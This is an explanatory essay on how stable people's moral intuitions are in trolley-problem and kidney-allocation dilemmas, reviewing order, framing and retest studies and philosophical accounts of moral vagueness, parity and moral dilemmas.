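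The theory does not explain every finding. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* describes order effects that run in both directions and calls them a puzzle it cannot yet explain.

### Did people learn something from the first case?

If attention explains the shift, the people who shift may not have made a mistake. Perhaps Footbridge draws their attention to something they should have noticed about Switch. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood make this point by distinguishing a real order effect, which shows up in a judgment made after someone has seen all the cases, from updating along the way. In most experiments, participants rate each case before they see the next. Someone who sees Switch first has already rated it by the time they learn anything from Footbridge, so people who saw the cases in different orders could end up with the same opinion even though their recorded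 answers differ.

Horne and Livengood add that the order in which people receive evidence can reasonably affect their judgment. A smile followed by a frown, for example, means something different from a frown followed by a smile. Perception also shows order effects, and we don't stop trusting our eyes because of them.

Schwitzgebel accepts that a newcomer might learn something, but doubts that an expert would. In the 2015 survey, 77 percent of the philosophers said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, and it is hard to see what they could learn from a minute with two familiar cases. He agrees that some order effects are harmless, but worries about how large and how frequent they are. In his experiments with Cushman, order shifted opinion by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

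Schwitzgebel also had evidence that met Horne and Livengood's own standard. In the 2012 experiment, participants gave their view of the doctrine of double effect after seeing all the cases. Among philosophers who had seen Switch before Footbridge, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen them in the reverse order. This result did not replicate in 2015, when the figures were 59 percent with Switch first and 62 percent with Switch second. His reply therefore rests mainly on the claim that experts have nothing left to learn from the cases. Learning could still explain part of the shift among people new to the cases.

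Another result from 2015 is harder to describe as learning. The doctrine of double effect treats Footbridge and Drop alike, because the agent uses the victim's body to stop the trolley in both. Yet 60 percent of the non-philosophers who had read Footbridge endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50 percent of those who had read Drop. The push in Footbridge probably made the contrast with Switch feel sharper, and people then endorsed a principle that seemed to explain that contrast, though the doctrine has nothing to do with pushing.

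### Do people know which of their answers are stable?

Regina Rini, another philosopher, found the 2012 results odd for a different reason. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years should be able to remember her usual answer rather than work one out for a survey, so the order of the questions should not affect it. Rini suspected that the philosophers whose answers shifted with the order had never settled on a view. If they knew this about themselves, and did not build theories on their intuitions about these cases, their unstable answers would do philosophy little harm.

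The 2015 survey asked participants whether they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect before taking part. Two in five philosophers said they had, but the order of the cases affected their answers as much as everyone else's. The same was true of the one in five philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues.

Rini was not convinced, because few academics would like to describe their professional opinions as unstable, and some may have said their views were stable to save face. She would rather test philosophers who rely on these intuitions in their work and consider them reliable. That would be a better test, though it would be hard to find enough of them. For now, a philosopher's assurance that her view of Switch is settled gives little reason to think she would have rated it the same if she had seen the cases in the other order.

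### Changing the words and changing the task

A framing effect is a change in someone's answer caused by wording that leaves the facts the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested for one with a case adapted from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Some participants read that one program would save 200 people, while the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the programs in terms of how many people would die. Saving 200 people means that 600 die, so the wording should not matter.

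The wording of the options strongly affected people's choices. In the first case philosophers read that offered a gamble, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 32 percent chose it when they mentioned lives saved. For other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. Philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects, or even experts on them, were no less affected by the wording.

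David Mandel has argued that people may be answering sensibly, because "200 people will be saved" could mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "600 people will die" that at least 600 will. On that reading, the safe option is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should know the numbers are meant to be exact. They also point out that the wording had less influence on the second case people read, which came after a similar case with the opposite framing. If people were just reading the words as Mandel suggests, they should have read them the same way both times.

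The verdict can also depend on whether people judge the options separately or together. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six experiments with 719 people in all. They compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act on its own, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together.

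A likely reason is that people find it hard to judge a number without another to compare it with. Someone who reads only about the direct killing pictures the act vividly but has no clear sense of whether the number of people saved is large. Someone who reads both cases together can easily see that one act saves many more lives without killing more people. A similar effect may explain Peter Unger's observation that people become more willing to sacrifice the man on skates when they have more options.

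Landy and colleagues found further reversals with a matching task, in which people typically supply a number that would make two options equally good. More people judged the direct killing to be better in this task than when they chose between the acts or rated them. The researchers take their results to support the view that people sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot, to suit the task, instead of recalling one they already hold. If so, it may be a mistake to ask which answer is the person's real one, at least in cases like these.

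### The same dilemmas a week later

The simplest test of stability is to ask people the same questions twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this with 288 people, nearly all of them British, in an experiment that Boerstler and colleagues cite as evidence that moral judgments are unstable. Participants judged six sacrificial dilemmas, each with five lives against one, and judged the same six again six to eight days later. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions so that people would be less likely to recognize the stories.

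People changed their ratings about half the time, and these changes averaged nearly two points. Many were only a matter of degree, but in 14 percent of cases, someone who had said the agent should act now said the agent should not, or the reverse. This figure ranged from 8 percent for the most stable dilemma to 20 percent for the least stable. The reversals averaged more than three and a half points, so they were not mainly small shifts around the middle of the scale. Still, 46 percent of participants never reversed themselves on any of the six dilemmas.

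The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to each other, and 0 would mean that the first rating was no guide to the second. Other researchers had found the same correlation in an earlier experiment. This is close to acceptable by the usual standards for psychological questionnaires. It looks less acceptable for labeling a person a utilitarian based on one dilemma, as some psychologists do, because about one person in seven would get a different label a week later.

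A change of mind is no cause for concern if the person has thought of a good reason for it, as Thomson had. To see how often this happened, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the dilemmas a third time, again after about a week, and 241 people gave usable answers. People who had been persuaded by a good reason should have kept their new answers, but those who had reversed a judgment between the first and second sessions were more likely than others to change again by the third. Nearly half the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, but only 16 percent said this had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflection also showed no consistent pattern of change.

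It is hard to believe that most of these reversals followed from an argument, but some may have. People are often poor at reporting why they changed their minds, and someone who hears a good argument on each side might well change twice. Careless answering may also explain some of the changes, though the researchers removed anyone who failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions.

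### Clear cases and close calls

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little support for the idea that people's answers are unstable because philosophers designed the dilemmas to be hard. The correlation they found for the dilemmas was not unusual compared with those for other moral questionnaires, many of which ask about general principles. Published figures for one such questionnaire range from 0.46 to 0.82. Their finding appears to conflict with that of Boerstler and colleagues, who found that hard choices about kidney patients were much less stable than easy ones.

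Boerstler and colleagues questioned each person in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeatedly showed participants six of the pairs of patients, shuffling the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their details. For each pair, they calculated how often a participant chose the patient he or she picked more often overall. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten scored 80 percent.

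In the larger of their two studies, people scored between 99.0 and 99.6 percent on the three pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and 85.8, 86.4 and 87.9 percent on the three that divided people. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. The researchers had recruited 82 people but left out those who answered fewer than half the questions. In the smaller study, with 19 people in the analysis, the gap was narrower, though only one of the pairs the researchers had expected to be controversial was.

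A score of 86 percent shows less stability than it seems to, because the lowest possible score is 50. A person who tossed a coin on each of twenty occasions would score about 59 percent on average, since one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. A person who chooses patient A 86 percent of the time will give two different answers about 24 percent of the time when asked twice, so the score doesn't mean that 14 percent of people change their answer from one occasion to the next.

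The two sets of results are compatible because they answer different questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had no clear cases of their own, so they compared one kind of hard case with questionnaires from other studies, which used different scales and waited different lengths of time before retesting. A correlation would also be a poor way to detect the stability of clear cases, because it depends on people keeping their positions relative to each other, and those positions barely differ when everyone gives nearly the same answer. Boerstler and colleagues gave the same people clear and disputed choices of the same kind and counted how often each person changed their answer. Their study is better evidence that disputed cases are less stable, although it used a small group of people and asked them to choose between kidney patients, which did not involve killing anyone.

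Haste does not seem to explain why people's answers on the disputed pairs were unstable. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice on a disputed pair than when they stuck to it, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on the pair that split 53 to 47. The amount of information does not explain the instability either. Every disputed pair differed in all five of the listed features, but so did one of the agreed pairs, and people were 99 percent stable on it.

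The better explanation is that the disputed choices were close for the people making them. To test this, the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, using a standard formula for choices between two options:

log (chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = the sum, over all features, of weight × (A's value − B's value)

If the sum is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either patient. The further it is from zero, the more predictable the choice. In the pair that split 53 to 47, the terms for years gained and time waited have opposite signs for someone who values both, and may nearly cancel out. On the disputed pairs, participants' answers were more stable when their own weights put the patients further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers estimated the weights partly from answers to these same pairs, which may have inflated the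 correlation somewhat. But the explanation also fits the longer response times and the stability of answers on the agreed pairs, where few plausible weights would make the choice close.

A group can split almost evenly even when most of its members answer consistently. The pair that split 53 to 47 had a stability of 86 percent, far higher than random answers would produce. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who usually made the same choice each time, and a smaller part came from people changing their answers.

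Boerstler and colleagues tried to measure how large that smaller part is. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models agreed about millions of possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed about 80 percent of the time, and models of different people about 73 percent. People do seem to change how they decide, but by less than the small gap between these figures suggests. The models used to compare a person with themselves were each built from a single session, while those used to compare different people were built from all their sessions, so the single-session models had more random error. Even for an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 89 percent of the time.

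For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Four changed an opinion during the conversation and six said they were unsure of their judgments, with some adding that more information about the patients might change their decision. People were working out what they thought as they explained it, which looks more like learning than like the unexplained reversals in the surveys. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that people may give a first answer before they have a settled view.

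### How a population can be steadier than its members

Knobe's conclusion that intuitions are surprisingly stable may seem to conflict with all this. He had expected the opposite, and he admits that he cannot explain the result. Much of his evidence comes from famous experiments that other researchers failed to replicate with more people. In one, 57 participants drank something sweet, neutral or disgustingly bitter, and those who had the bitter drink judged other people's behavior much more harshly. The effect disappeared when the experiment was repeated with 1,137 participants. An analysis of 51 studies of disgust, some involving filthy desks or the sound of vomiting, found that disgust had almost no influence on moral judgment after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Puzzles meant to put people in a reflective mood did not reliably change their answers to moral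 dilemmas either.

Knobe accepts that order affects answers to Switch, but sees this as an exception. He argues that if circumstances generally swayed people's intuitions, order should affect all sorts of cases, but even among trolley cases it mostly affects Switch. He would also classify framing effects differently, because people's inconsistent responses to two descriptions of the same facts appear in many cultures and may be very stable.

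His evidence makes some explanations of wavering less likely. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that people might have answered differently in different weeks because they were tired, drunk, or sitting next to a smelly bin. If deliberate attempts to disgust people barely change their moral judgments, an ordinary bad smell probably doesn't account for many reversals. Closely balanced considerations seem a better explanation, since a small influence can change the answer of someone who is almost evenly divided.

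But Knobe is mainly concerned with patterns of answers across groups and situations, and those patterns can stay the same while individuals change their answers. If 14 percent of a population reversed their verdict on a dilemma within a week, half of them in each direction, a second poll would give the same percentages as the first.

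## Is there a right answer in a borderline case?

If there is a right answer to whether the bystander may push the man off the bridge, someone who says in March that he may and in April that he may not was wrong at least once. Philosophers disagree about whether every such question has a right answer. Their disagreement is easiest to follow in a case where only a number changes.

In Footbridge, pushing the large man seems plainly wrong if his death would save only one person. If it would save a million, perhaps because the trolley is carrying a bomb into a city, many people think the bystander may push him. Wen, a philosopher at New York University, similarly says that many people would permit killing one person to save a billion but not to save five, and that at least some of them find it vague whether killing is permissible for numbers in between. Nobody can name the number at which pushing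 becomes permissible, and it is hard to believe that one extra life makes the difference.

### Small steps from one to a million

These beliefs conflict, as a short argument shows.

1. It is wrong to push the man to save one person.
2. For any N, if it is wrong to push him to save N people, it is wrong to push him to save N + 1.
3. So it is wrong to push him to save a million people.

Getting from one to a million takes 999,999 uses of the second premise, each of which looks harmless. The argument also works in reverse. If the bystander may push to save a million, and one life never makes the difference, he may push to save one. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because in the oldest version someone removes grains from a heap one at a time, and no single removal seems to stop it from being a heap.

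Other moral questions have the same structure. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, imagines a father watching his two-year-old in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and no particular second seems to make the difference. Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, borrows a case about blood tests. Drawing 5,000 millilitres from a person is definitely wrong, and if drawing one millilitre less never makes it right, then drawing a single millilitre is wrong too.

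Some moral theories avoid the paradox on the bridge. Act utilitarians reject the first premise, because when N is one the two outcomes are equally bad and the bystander may do either. Absolutists accept the conclusion and would not push someone even to save a million people. The paradox is a problem for those who think, as most people probably do, that killing is wrong when it saves a few but permissible when it saves a great many.

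### Can a prohibition have a threshold?

Threshold deontology turns this common opinion into a theory. On this view, we must obey certain prohibitions, such as the one on killing, unless enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander attacked it in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), he worries that thresholds are ad hoc and arbitrary, and that deontologists add them only to escape counterexamples. If the bystander may not push the man because the man is not his to use, it is unclear why more people on the track should change that. It is also unclear why the threshold should be 1,000 people rather than 900.

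Alexander also noticed an odd consequence. If the threshold is 1,000 and the trolley is heading for 999 people, a rescuer could apparently make the killing permissible by luring one more person onto the track.

One reply to the charge that the threshold is ad hoc is that it needn't be an extra rule. The man's claim not to be killed is a strong reason against pushing him, each endangered life is a reason for it, and the threshold is the point at which the reasons for pushing become stronger. But this makes the prohibition one strong reason among others instead of a side constraint.

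Schoenfield points out that the charge of arbitrariness assumes a precise threshold. If it is vague how many lives are enough, there may be no exact number to call arbitrary. The rescuer would then gain nothing by luring one more person onto the track, but might still gain something by luring a few thousand. Absolutists face a version of the same problem, because they must say how large a risk of killing someone is too large.

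### A sharp line that nobody can find

The simplest response to the paradox is that its second premise is false. If at every N pushing is either wrong or not wrong, and it is wrong at one and not wrong at a million, then there must be a last number at which it is wrong, say 8,214. The best argument for this view is that it follows from ordinary logic. Timothy Williamson defended it for vague words in general in *Vagueness* (1994), and philosophers call it epistemicism because it treats vagueness as a kind of ignorance. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, finds what looks like an early version in Samuel Clarke's lectures of 1704 and 1705. Clarke compared right and wrong to two colors that blend so gradually that even a skilful eye cannot tell where one ends, though they are as different as white and black.

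Williamson argues that we can't find the line because the boundary of "bald" depends on how everyone uses the word, and slightly different usage would have moved it. Even someone who guessed the exact number of hairs correctly could easily have been wrong, so the guess would not be knowledge.

This explanation is hard to extend to morality. In Schoenfield's example, a couple agonize over whether it would be permissible to end a pregnancy at 150 days. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and after studying it they know that the abortion is permissible. Someone could sensibly settle a question about baldness this way, but not a moral question. If the moral line does not depend on usage, epistemicists need another reason why we can't find it.

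Dougherty describes two further worries about sharp moral lines. One is that we think permissible killing is hugely different from wrongful killing, which is hard to square with the idea that one life in 8,000 could separate them. The other is that some philosophers deny there can be moral facts nobody could know, because such facts couldn't guide anyone. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that various recent objections to epistemicism fail. A believer in sharp lines could also say that our ignorance of this one is ordinary, like our ignorance of the number of stars. Schoenfield accepts that this position is consistent but says it amounts to denying that morality is vague at all.

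If there is a hidden line, we should expect people's answers to waver near it, as they do when people judge which of two nearly equal weights is heavier. The agent should then treat the case as one of uncertainty, but J. Robert G. Williams (2017) shows in *Indeterminate Oughts* that how she should respond depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose that an outcome is worth 1 if it counts as keeping a promise and 0 if it does not, and that the agent thinks the two equally likely. If her uncertainty is like uncertainty about facts, she should value the outcome at 0.5 and prefer an alternative worth 0.8. If it is uncertainty about what is valuable, Williams thinks she should not average. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and she can't tell whether the alternative is better. He leans towards the first treatment but knows of no compelling argument for it.

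### No fact near the line

There may be no exact number of lives saved at which pushing the man becomes permissible. On this view, pushing is wrong at some numbers and permissible at others, and in between there is no fact either way. This explains why nobody can name the threshold, and it gives moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, a way to account for lasting disagreement. Russ Shafer-Landau argued in 1994 that realists need not think every moral question has an answer. Constantinescu quotes him as saying that where no verdict is uniquely correct, even ideal judges would fail to converge on one.

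One objection is that ideal judges would agree that the case is borderline. Dougherty compares such cases to the question of whether a one-year-old cat is still a kitten, which people don't argue about for long. Some realists reply that two people who both call a case borderline don't disagree, even though they haven't agreed on a verdict. But people who argue about Footbridge think they disagree, so if the case is borderline, this account implies that they share a mistaken assumption. Derek Parfit accepted something like this, and suggested that people would often stop disagreeing if they no longer assumed that an act must be either wrong or not wrong.

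If a borderline case has no right answer, our language could be the reason. Perhaps we never settled what "permissible" covers, just as we never settled how few hairs make a man bald. Schoenfield's anthropologist is a problem for this explanation too, because if usage fixes the word's meaning, studying usage should resolve some moral doubts. A defender can answer that usage is also unsettled in a real borderline case, so the anthropologist's records would contain no answer.

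Schoenfield's alternative is that morality itself is vague, and would remain so even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. She argues by elimination. If the meaning of "permissible" shifts with small changes in how people use the word, the anthropologist can resolve moral doubts. If the meaning doesn't shift, something other than usage must fix it, presumably morality, and any remaining vagueness must come from morality too. Her conclusion depends on there being moral facts independent of how we think and talk. Many philosophers reject the idea that the world itself can be vague. She does not defend that idea, and she allows that they may take her argument as a reason to give up moral realism.

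Both versions have trouble with the edges of the gray area. If there is no fact about whether pushing is permissible for numbers between 1,000 and 100,000, it seems there must be a first number for which there is no fact, which is as hard to believe as a first number at which pushing becomes permissible. Saying that the edges are vague too only raises the same question about where that vagueness begins.

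This account predicts wavering for a slightly different reason. Constantinescu notes that a borderline case has strong reasons on both sides, so a person may feel ambivalent and people may disagree.

Suppose that in borderline cases the claim "pushing is permissible" is neither true nor false. It is then less clear what the agent may do. If agents may do only what is truly permissible, no option is allowed when every option is borderline, and J. Robert G. Williams objects that nobody can follow the advice to "do neither". If agents may do anything that is not truly forbidden, the rule is too lax. Williams imagines someone who has promised to bring a bower bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Surely she should bring the spoon, but this rule permits either. One repair is to say that truth comes in degrees and that she should choose whichever act is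 permissible to the highest degree.

Williams also offers a repair that does not need degrees of truth. Both acts are allowed in the sense that neither is definitely wrong, but a good person will bring the spoon because that is the only reliable way to do right. So on the bridge, if it is unclear whether the bystander may push the man but clear that he need not, he should leave the man alone. He has no safe option only when it is unclear whether he must push or must not.

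An agent facing a borderline case still has to decide. Williams argued in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) that such a choice is arbitrary when the agent makes it but constrains what he may choose later. Someone who decides that 10,000 lives are enough has adopted a policy for similar cases. Nobody neutral can blame him, because blaming him means taking a side on a question that has no answer.

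### Neither better, worse nor equal

Another explanation is that the options cannot be ranked in the usual way. The small-improvement argument for this view does not need a long series of steps. Suppose 10,000 people are in danger and pushing seems neither better nor worse than refraining.

1. Pushing to save 10,000 is neither better nor worse than refraining.
2. Pushing to save 10,001 is better than pushing to save 10,000, because it saves one more person at no extra cost.
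3. If pushing to save 10,000 were exactly as good as refraining, pushing to save 10,001 would be better than refraining.
4. But pushing to save 10,001 is not better than refraining. The choice is as hard as before.
5. So pushing to save 10,000 and refraining are not equally good either.

A small advantage for one option breaks a real tie, but it may not settle a hard moral choice. In an example from Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, someone is giving to charity and can pay by Visa or Mastercard. If Visa adds half a percent to the donation, she should use Visa. Half a percent would not help her decide between repaying a debt and sending the money to her home village in an emergency.

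Joseph Raz called options like these incommensurable, meaning that neither is better or worse than the other and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang thinks they are comparable, but by a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". The choice between the kidney patients, which split people 53 to 47, might be an example, since giving one of them an extra month of life would hardly make it easy.

John Broome proposed a rival explanation in 1997. He thought that one option may well be better than the other or equal to it, but it is vague which. Williams sets out a simple version in which an act's overall value is A × x + (1 − A) × y. Here x and y are the act's values by two different standards, and A, a number between 0 and 1, is the exchange rate between them. Some rates are clearly wrong, but within a certain range there is no fact about which is correct.

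On the bridge, the exchange rate is the number of lives that count for as much as the wrong of killing the man. Suppose this is somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000, with no fact about where. With 10,000 people in danger, pushing is better at rates below 10,000 and refraining is better at rates above it. Adding one person changes almost nothing, so the choice remains hard. If Broome is right, the first and fourth steps of the argument are too strong. The most we can say at each step is that neither option is *definitely* better, which doesn't imply that a fourth relation exists.

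Chang objects that hard choices leave a residue that borderline cases do not. After we decide to call a man bald, we have nothing left to wonder about, but someone who has repaid the debt may still wonder whether she did the right thing. Williams replies that the difference lies in the stakes. In one of his cases, Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body so thoroughly that there will be no fact about whether Omega, the person who comes out, is her. She can aim the machine so that Omega lands on the railway points and diverts a train. This would save Beta, who otherwise has an 80 percent chance of dying, but give Omega a 90 percent chance of dying. Diverting the train is heroic if Omega is Alpha, but otherwise it puts a stranger in greater danger than Beta was in. The difficulty does not come from weighing different values, but Williams thinks Alpha would have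 reason to be uneasy whatever she did, because the process that led to her decision could as easily have led to the opposite one.

This seems a good answer to Chang. Broome's explanation also has the advantage of not adding a new relation such as parity. Anyone who believes in parity must still say at what number the options stop being on a par, and will probably need vagueness to do that.

On Chang's view, if two options are on a par, we may choose either, so someone who answers differently from one week to the next may have made no mistake. But the two choices can be bad in combination. Suppose a bystander can save 10,001 people by pushing the man off the bridge and decides not to. The trolley kills one of them, but he gets another chance to stop it before it reaches the other 10,000, and this time he pushes. Each choice seems permissible on its own, but the man on the bridge is dead, and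 so is one person whom pushing at the start would have saved.

Chang concludes that once we have chosen, we should resolve similar cases the same way, and Williams agrees. Sarah Moss criticizes Williams's theory in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, arguing that rationality places no fundamental demands on how our choices at different times fit together. On her view, what we should do now depends on what we think and want now. The life lost through the bystander's choices still matters, but the loss does not show that his second choice was irrational when he made it.

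### Could every option be wrong?

So far we have assumed that the bystander can avoid doing wrong, even if he can't tell how. Some philosophers think there are genuine dilemmas, in which whatever the agent does is wrong. When 10,000 lives are at stake, perhaps the bystander wrongs the man if he pushes him and wrongs the 10,000 if he doesn't.

The main argument for this view comes from regret. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams discussed Agamemnon, who has to sacrifice his daughter or abandon the expedition he leads. Even if he is sure he acted for the best, he will feel terrible about it. When two of our beliefs conflict and we reject one, we stop believing it, but a duty we override doesn't disappear in this way. Williams thought regret was a sign that the duty still had force. Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), added that guilt can be appropriate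 whichever option the agent takes.

Critics have said that dilemmas are contradictory. If the bystander ought to push and ought to refrain, it seems he ought to do both. But "ought" implies "can", and he can't do both. Bernard Williams rejected the step from two separate duties to one combined duty. Marcus argued that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible situation. She gave the example of a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The players have no way to settle a red ace against a black two, but with a lucky shuffle no such conflict comes up.

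The argument from regret is less convincing. Bernard Williams himself later described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel much worse than a bystander would, and we would think less of him if he did not, but he did nothing wrong. So terrible feelings can be appropriate without wrongdoing. A defender can reply that guilt differs from regret and is appropriate only after wrongdoing. But then we must know that Agamemnon did wrong before we can call his guilt appropriate, so his guilt cannot be our evidence that he did wrong.

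Anyone who believes in moral dilemmas also has to say where the dilemmas begin. If the bystander could save only one person by acting, he clearly does no wrong by refraining, and it is hard to believe that refraining becomes wrong at some exact number of people.

If every option is wrong, people may give different answers depending on which wrong they have in mind. Someone who consistently believes that both options are wrong could also give answers that look unstable in a survey that asks only whether the agent should act. On this view, the bystander has no permissible option, although one wrong can still be worse than the other. Marcus thought the view's practical value was that it gives us a reason to arrange our lives and institutions so that fewer such conflicts arise.

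### If the answer depends on us

The remaining possibility is that moral answers depend on people's attitudes. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman think that an act is right or wrong only relative to something like an agreement among a group. Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude like disapproval rather than a belief about a moral fact. The best argument for both views is that they explain why people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about morality, without assuming further facts that nobody can find.

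If our attitudes are unsettled when N is 10,000, there may be no right answer at that number. A relativist can say that the group never agreed on such cases. Expressivists have a harder time explaining what it is to judge that an act is borderline wrong. Dougherty suggests that such a judgment might be uncertainty, ambivalence between attitudes, or the absence of any fact about which attitude one has.

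The main difficulty for relativism is that people who wonder whether they may push a man in front of the trolley are not usually wondering what they or their neighbors feel. If the answer depended on the bystander's present attitudes, a psychologist could tell him whether to push by measuring them, and someone who said yes on Monday and no on Tuesday might have been right both times. Relativists can avoid this by appealing to the attitudes people would have after full reflection. But those attitudes might be definite even if present ones are not, and then there would be a right answer to discover.

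These views fit well with the evidence that people sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot. They also give an agent with unsettled attitudes some freedom, because he may help settle the answer by making up his mind, rather than guessing at it. An error theorist, who thinks that all moral claims are false, would say that borderline cases are not special, because there is no fact about whether pushing is right, however many people it would save.

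### What wavering can and cannot show

All of these accounts lead us to expect unstable answers in borderline cases, so finding them gives us little reason to prefer one account over another. Close choices produced the wavering in the kidney study, but this doesn't help us decide between the accounts, because a choice can be close whether or not there is a sharp line.

Unstable answers don't show that a question has no right answer, since people also waver when they judge by eye which of two lines is longer, even when one is. We also can't locate the gray area by finding where people waver. Many people change their rating of Switch after reading about Footbridge, but it may still be a fact that the bystander is permitted to turn the trolley to save five.

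Wavering would be stronger evidence that there is no line if it persisted in people who knew all the relevant facts, had heard every argument and were paying full attention. This would rule out many ordinary mistakes, but an epistemicist could still say that the line was too fine for anyone to detect. The sorites argument is better evidence, because it would be just as puzzling if everyone gave the same answers every week.

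## Should unstable intuitions count as evidence?

Anyone who thinks Switch has a right answer has little to go on except her intuition about the case, which may be different next week. Philosophers have proposed three responses. We can treat every intuition as evidence but give unstable ones less weight. We can build a theory on the stable ones and use it to decide the other cases. Or we can stop relying on intuitions about cases, and either reason from general principles or suspend judgment.

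### Giving shaky intuitions less weight

The American philosopher Michael Huemer defends a principle called phenomenal conservatism. As Bedke describes it, if something seems true to you and you believe it for that reason, your belief has some justification, though other evidence can defeat it. We trust our eyes and memories on the same basis. So if it seems to you that the bystander may turn the trolley, you have some justification for believing it. Learning that it would have seemed otherwise if you had considered Footbridge first weakens that justification.

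Huemer thinks that culture, evolution, self-interest and strong emotion can distort intuitions, and that we tend to overgeneralize when we think in the abstract. He puts more trust in formal intuitions, such as that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. These seem less open to distortion, but we can't use them to determine whether saving five lives justifies killing one person.

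The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick set stricter conditions for relying on a claim that seems self-evident. The claim must be clear and precise, survive careful reflection, be consistent with the other claims we accept as self-evident, and not be denied by experts. The usual verdict on Switch fails the last condition because Thomson came to deny it. If a person's answer changes every week, it fails the consistency condition even if no expert disagrees with her.

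Ross would have expected people to waver over Switch, since he claimed insight only into what counts for or against an act, not into which considerations outweigh the others. Bedke points out that the experiments mostly test overall verdicts, so they don't undermine this more modest claim. Someone who can't decide whether to turn the trolley may never doubt that the man's death counts against turning it. This is a good defense of Ross, but it doesn't help the bystander decide what to do.

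Kamm relies on overall verdicts, even about very intricate cases, and revises her principles when a firm verdict contradicts them. Kauppinen defends this method in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*. To find out which features of an act make a moral difference, we need pairs of cases that differ in only one of them. We also need to judge the cases without applying the principle we are testing, since otherwise the principle would always pass. A verdict reached this way can still be wrong. Kauppinen thinks the verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop is a good reason to reject double effect, but not a conclusive one.

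Philosophers might judge these cases better than other people do, just as physicists are better at physics. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues object that experts in many fields learn from quick, clear feedback on their mistakes, which philosophers never get. Kauppinen agrees that the comparison with physicists proves little. But he argues that philosophers show their skill when they consider a case alongside related ones and know which theories depend on it, context that surveys remove. Philosophers also revise their first verdicts, criticize each other and defer to specialists.

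The reply about context is only partly convincing, because comparing cases can also mislead. Participants in the order experiments compared Switch with another case, and their ratings depended on which came first. Criticism from colleagues is a better safeguard, but it gives a philosopher weaker feedback than a chess player gets from losing a game after a blunder, because she learns only that others disagree with her.

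Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks we need to check an intuition before it can justify anything. He compares relying on intuitions that vary between people to picking one thermometer from a box of a hundred when we know some are unreliable. Bedke thinks this goes too far, because it can still be reasonable to trust our own eyes after hearing that other people see something differently. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow argue that an intuition doesn't need independent support if we can assure ourselves that the usual distortions don't affect it. One such check is whether the order of the cases affects people's judgments. Reading about the trolley first does not change how people judge the surgeon in Transplant, but the order does affect how they judge Switch.

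### Letting the clear cases decide

The philosopher John Rawls described a method, reflective equilibrium, that can do without unstable intuitions. As *Fresh Air?* (Tersman 2007) explains, we start with our considered judgments, which are roughly those that we hold with some confidence, that rest on good information and sound reasoning, and that self-interest and prejudice have not distorted. We then look for the theory that fits them best. Where the theory conflicts with a judgment, we change the theory or, if we have an independent reason to doubt the judgment, give up the judgment. We repeat this until the theory and our remaining judgments agree, and can then apply the theory to cases we were unsure about.

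A verdict that someone reverses within a week, for no reason she can give, should not count as one of her considered judgments. But she may not know which of her verdicts are unstable. The order in which the cases were presented affected philosophers who said they had a stable opinion about the trolley problem as much as it affected everyone else, so answering the question twice is a better test of stability than feeling confident.

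The method might settle Switch by setting it aside and starting from three firmer verdicts: Foot's driver may steer towards the one man, the bystander on the bridge may not push, and the surgeon may not operate. The doctrine of double effect fits all three. It also implies that the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley, because the man's death would be a side effect. This gives someone who wavered about Switch a reason to think that turning the trolley is permissible.

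Foot's own account fits the same three verdicts, but the two theories differ on Switch, the case we wanted to settle. On her account, the bystander may not turn the trolley because, unlike her driver, he would be killing one person in order to help others.

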